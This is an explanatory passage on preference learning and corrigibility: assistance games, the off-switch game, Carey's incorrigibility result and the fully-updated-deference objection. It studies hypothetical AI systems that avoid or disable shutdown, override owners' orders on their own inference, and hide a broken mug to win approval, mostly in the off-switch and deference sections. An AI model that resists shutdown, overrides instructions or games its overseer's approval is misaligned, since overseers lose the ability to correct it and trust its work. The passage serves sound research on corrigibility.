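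Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two assumptions about how the person learns. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner estimates each option's value and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β. Their estimates approach the true values over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what the observer can predict with an average error that also shrinks to zero.

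| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured to be possible |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with the same goals would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured to be possible |
| The value of every action, apart from a constant | Impossible | Possible |

The answers are the same for one repeated choice and for tasks in which actions lead to new states.

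An observer can predict a no-regret learner's best action by copying the learner's last action. If values lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's, so it also becomes negligible on average. In a task with many states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state.

Nothing more is possible in general, because a no-regret learner never has to show how they feel about the alternatives. Suppose a user watches only thrillers from the first day. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally. They have no regret in either case, and the service can't tell which is true. If thrillers become unavailable, there is no basis for choosing what to recommend instead.

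A Boltzmann learner keeps trying the other options, and how often they do so shows what those options are worth. The observer counts all the learner's choices so far and finds the values that would produce those frequencies, as with the commuter's two routes.

Suppose the commuter moves to a new town and takes routes A and B equally often for 20 days, then learns their true values and takes A on 80% of days. With β = 1, the true gap between the values is again 1.39. The observer estimates 1.05 after 100 days and 1.35 after 1,000, because the first 20 days become a smaller share of the data. The guarantee is weaker for options that the person rarely tries. The results that would remove this weakness are only conjectured, so the table marks some of the easier goals as unproved.

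Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people may never estimate values perfectly, whereas a Boltzmann learner eventually does. Whether someone comes close depends on the feedback they get. For example, someone watching a film knows by the end whether they enjoyed it. The owner who hurries sees the broken mugs, but may blame bad luck and never change.

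## Following an instruction or acting on what the person seems to want

Suppose the household robot has worked out that its owner hates broken mugs, and the owner now tells it to carry a mug quickly. The robot could obey, or it could treat the order as a mistake and carry the mug carefully. A robot that has only stored instructions has no reason not to obey, but one with a model of its owner has to decide whether to trust the order or the model.

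### When inference beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model this conflict as a repeated game. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or another. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Only the person knows the weights, and they choose their orders by the Boltzmann formula. One robot always obeys. The other estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns by not simply obeying:

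$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

If the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence, Δ can't be negative, because obeying is always one of its options. In the kitchen, careful carrying is worth 9 and quick carrying 7. The table shows what the robot gains once it has learned these values.

| Owner's β | Orders for careful carrying | Average reward from obeying | Advantage of always carrying carefully |
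|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 8.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 8.46 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 88% | 8.76 | 0.24 |

Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never errs. A robot has more to gain from acting on what the person seems to want when that person is unreliable, but it also takes longer to learn, since each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

The result depends on the robot's list of features. For example, a robot whose features cover only time and breakages can't consider that its quick footsteps might wake a sleeping baby. If its owner orders it to slow down while it carries an unbreakable cup, it can explain the order only as a mistake. In simulations with ten actions per round, a robot with missing features could do worse than an obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did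 better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been its only order. With the right features, almost any single order is the best one under some set of weights, so a robot that picks the most likely weights should nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

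The simulated people made only random errors, but the owner who underestimates the risk of hurrying might order quick carrying four times out of five. An obedient robot would average 7.4, the same as its owner. A robot that concluded that its owner likes speed would hurry every time and earn 7. The ten-order test wouldn't detect the problem, because a taste for speed would explain the orders well. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until then.

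### Assistance games

In that model, the person gives orders without considering what the robot will learn from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person an active partner. The researchers see two flaws in plain IRL. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee itself, when it should fetch coffee for its owner. Second, IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who wanted a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

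In a cooperative IRL game, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world. The reward depends on parameters θ that only the person knows, and both players receive the same reward. They look for the pair of policies that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^{\text{person}}, a_t^{\text{robot}};\, \theta)\Big]$$

The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn about θ and the person a reason to teach, so the designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This reduces the problem to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. Solving it is still hard, but exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two agents with private information.

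They use an example about office supplies to show why teaching matters. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. First the person makes two items of their choice. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| What the person makes | Value of those items | What an IRL robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
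|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Two staples are the better choice for someone working alone. But the robot would take them as evidence of a strong preference for staples, since θ averages 0.25 among people who prefer them. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. In the optimal pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

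Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid with several rewarding areas. A simulated person first steered the robot, which learned by maximum entropy IRL and was then put down in a random square. An expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher instead chose a path τ that maximised

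$$w\cdot\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_w - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

where w is the true reward weights, φ(τ) is the path's features, φ_w is the features the robot would expect from someone with those weights, and η sets how much the person cares about teaching. This path visited several good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, with 3 or 10 features, robots with a teacher had lower regret and more accurate reward estimates.

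These teachers knew exactly how the robot would interpret them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what can happen when a robot doesn't expect to be taught. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure of B. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's belief in A rises from 20% to only 33%, because someone who wanted B might have done the same. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes B. Neither move gets the person A, however rational the robot assumes them to be.

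Their remedy is a robot that assumes the person knows how a plain IRL robot would react. It expects someone who wanted B to make that clear by starting on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. But a person who wanted B and started at the side out of habit would get A.

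### The off-switch game

A person can also correct a robot by switching it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would allow this. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In their game, the robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to the person. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

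$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U. A perfectly rational person permits good actions and blocks bad ones, so waiting never hurts, and it helps whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the kitchen robot is 60% sure that rearranging the cupboards is worth 10, and otherwise it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting for the owner to decide is worth 6 if the owner always judges correctly. If the owner judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 60%. In this example, the robot defers only if it trusts its owner's judgement more than its own first guess, so a robot that was 95% sure would wait only for an owner who was right more than 95% of the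 time.

When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition for waiting is

$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;>\; |\mu|\,\Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot})$$

The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on U. The right side is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A car driving a toddler to preschool does better to ignore the passenger, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason.

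Designers could make a robot more likely to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

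### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can remove the corrigibility that seems to arise in the off-switch game without extra design.

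A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows θ and recommends an action. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. These robots calculate the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ, so they take it whatever the person recommends. When θ is 1, the result is −50. This happens in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% contribute at most 1.9, and people would be better off without the robot.

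Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and nothing from stopping, and no instruction can change those expectations, because its uncertainty doesn't cover the error. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can always recommend the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

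But a faulty robot that can avoid the switch will do so. Carey considers rewarding it for cooperating. A large reward for shutting down makes even working robots shut themselves down. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by carrying on is enough only if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off. If the robot gains even slightly from avoiding the switch, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else, it will do so.

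Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' ten-order test would miss. Suppose faulty software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot would predict its owner's orders perfectly and then carry them out wrongly forever. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks assistance games could describe such a system, but doesn't provide one.

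### The "fully updated deference" objection

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a website about AI alignment, raises a difficulty that doesn't require a programming error. An AI system is unsure which of three goals is right. It starts pursuing the first, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. With some invented scores, its options might look like this:

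| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two remaining goals | 3 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and pursue it | Nearly 10 |

With only the first two options, the system would shut down willingly, but the third is better still if the system is more capable than people. The same problem already exists in the off-switch game. Once the cupboard robot's confidence has risen from 60% to 99%, it waits only if the owner's judgement is more than 99% reliable. A system that can foresee this has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

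The system is willing to shut down only because it believes that what people do reflects the right goal. That same belief lets it learn about the goal by watching them, so designers can't solve the problem by preventing this learning.

Defenders of assistance games reply that there may be nothing wrong with such a system. If the right goal is among its hypotheses and it interprets people correctly, it resists shutdown only when shutting down would leave people worse off. On this view, the objection is about wrong starting assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates such assumptions with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and so tries to learn only which colour they prefer.

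Critics answer that people want an off switch precisely because the starting assumptions may be wrong. So the reply is right about the source of the problem, but people still need the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument supports the critics, since a system with a wrong theory of people's mistakes can't discover this just by watching more behaviour. Defenders can also argue that the system will never finish learning, or that better human models may arrive quickly enough to be safe for each new generation of AI. The second argument works only if research on human decision-making keeps pace with AI.

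### How far assistance games have been scaled

Early experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1 point.

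PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead.

The assistant also needed simulated people to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Human models that planned for maximum reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings finished about 9%. A combination of imitation and planning reached 26%, so the researchers used that. They then tested four set-ups with this simulated person:

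| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Trained to predict what people do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Trained further to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They liked how it learned from corrections: when a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed similar ones. The researchers didn't compare it with full RLHF, because a single action, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge. The task was also favourable in that every participant had a definite house to build.

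For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one model to play a person with a hidden task and another to judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person, but the judge would have to recognise good work reliably.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses assistance games to decide when a language model should ask a question. Its system, REVOIR, lists and weights possible intentions behind a request. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

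Suppose the owner says "put the mug away" and is equally likely to mean the dishwasher or the shelf. The right place scores 10 points and the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 1 for the owner's trouble. If the robot can't undo a mistake, guessing scores 5 on average and asking scores 9, so it should ask. If the owner can correct a wrong guess, which also subtracts 1, guessing averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, so the robot should guess.

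On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they asked fewer questions when set to reason more. Because a language model played the users, the test doesn't show how real people would react to the questions.

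An assistant can also help without guessing the person's final goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a training method that aims to increase the user's ability to affect what happens. In programming, the assistant is trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the user has a real decision to make.

### What advanced AI should aim at

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the papers on assistance games and the off switch, argues that no machine should have a fixed purpose. People state their purposes badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A capable machine with a badly stated purpose would also have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it. Russell would rather build machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, and which are uncertain what those preferences are. According to Laidlaw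 and colleagues, Russell argued in 2019 that assistance games could be the core of a method for controlling superintelligent AI.

Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from comparisons of clips, has looked for designs that don't need a correct theory of what people want. One of his proposals is a system that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. Like TAMER, it leaves the long-term consequences to the person's judgement, so it has no goal of its own to protect by resisting the off switch. But the overseer can miss things, and the system won't correct for that. If the owner would approve of a clean floor without looking under the carpet, the robot may still hide the broken mug there.

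Another proposal is imitation. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a learner that tries to behave so much like a person that a second program can't tell them apart. This can go wrong if the learner can't do everything the person does. In a video game, the person might sometimes collect a star that the learner can't reach. The second program learns that whoever collects stars is human, and the learner wastes time chasing stars instead of scoring points. Christiano suggests the person stop collecting stars, so that the learner has something it can copy.

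Christiano argues that a system trained to imitate people could still far exceed what people can do alone, because the people it imitates can use AI systems themselves. He calls it an open question whether this would make full use of AI's abilities. He sees it as a more immediate problem that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal in another way.

A third option is to build advanced AI to follow instructions. Its designers wouldn't have to specify human values in advance, and people could change their minds as they saw the results. The case for obeying is especially strong when the instruction is to stop. If an unnecessary stop does 9 units of harm and ignoring a necessary one does 200, obeying every stop is better as long as at least one in 23 is necessary. A robot with a wrong reward function might calculate this differently, which is why Carey argues for keeping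 the shutdown module separate from the rest of the system.

The case is weaker for other instructions. The person giving them may be mistaken, malicious or, like the toddler in the car, unable to understand the situation. A powerful system that obeyed anyone would give great power to whoever controlled it. No system can avoid inference altogether, because even "put the mug away" leaves out where it should go. Using inference to fill such gaps is less risky than using it to overrule a clear instruction, because the person has not ruled out the result.

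Developers' published rules combine the two approaches. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and those above instructions from users. They tell the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but not to pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider people's deeper goals and unstated standards. Claude may object through legitimate channels if Anthropic tries to stop or correct it, but may not resist by deception or sabotage. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude only to conform, because such a model would have no other values to guide it if it ever rejected an instruction to conform.
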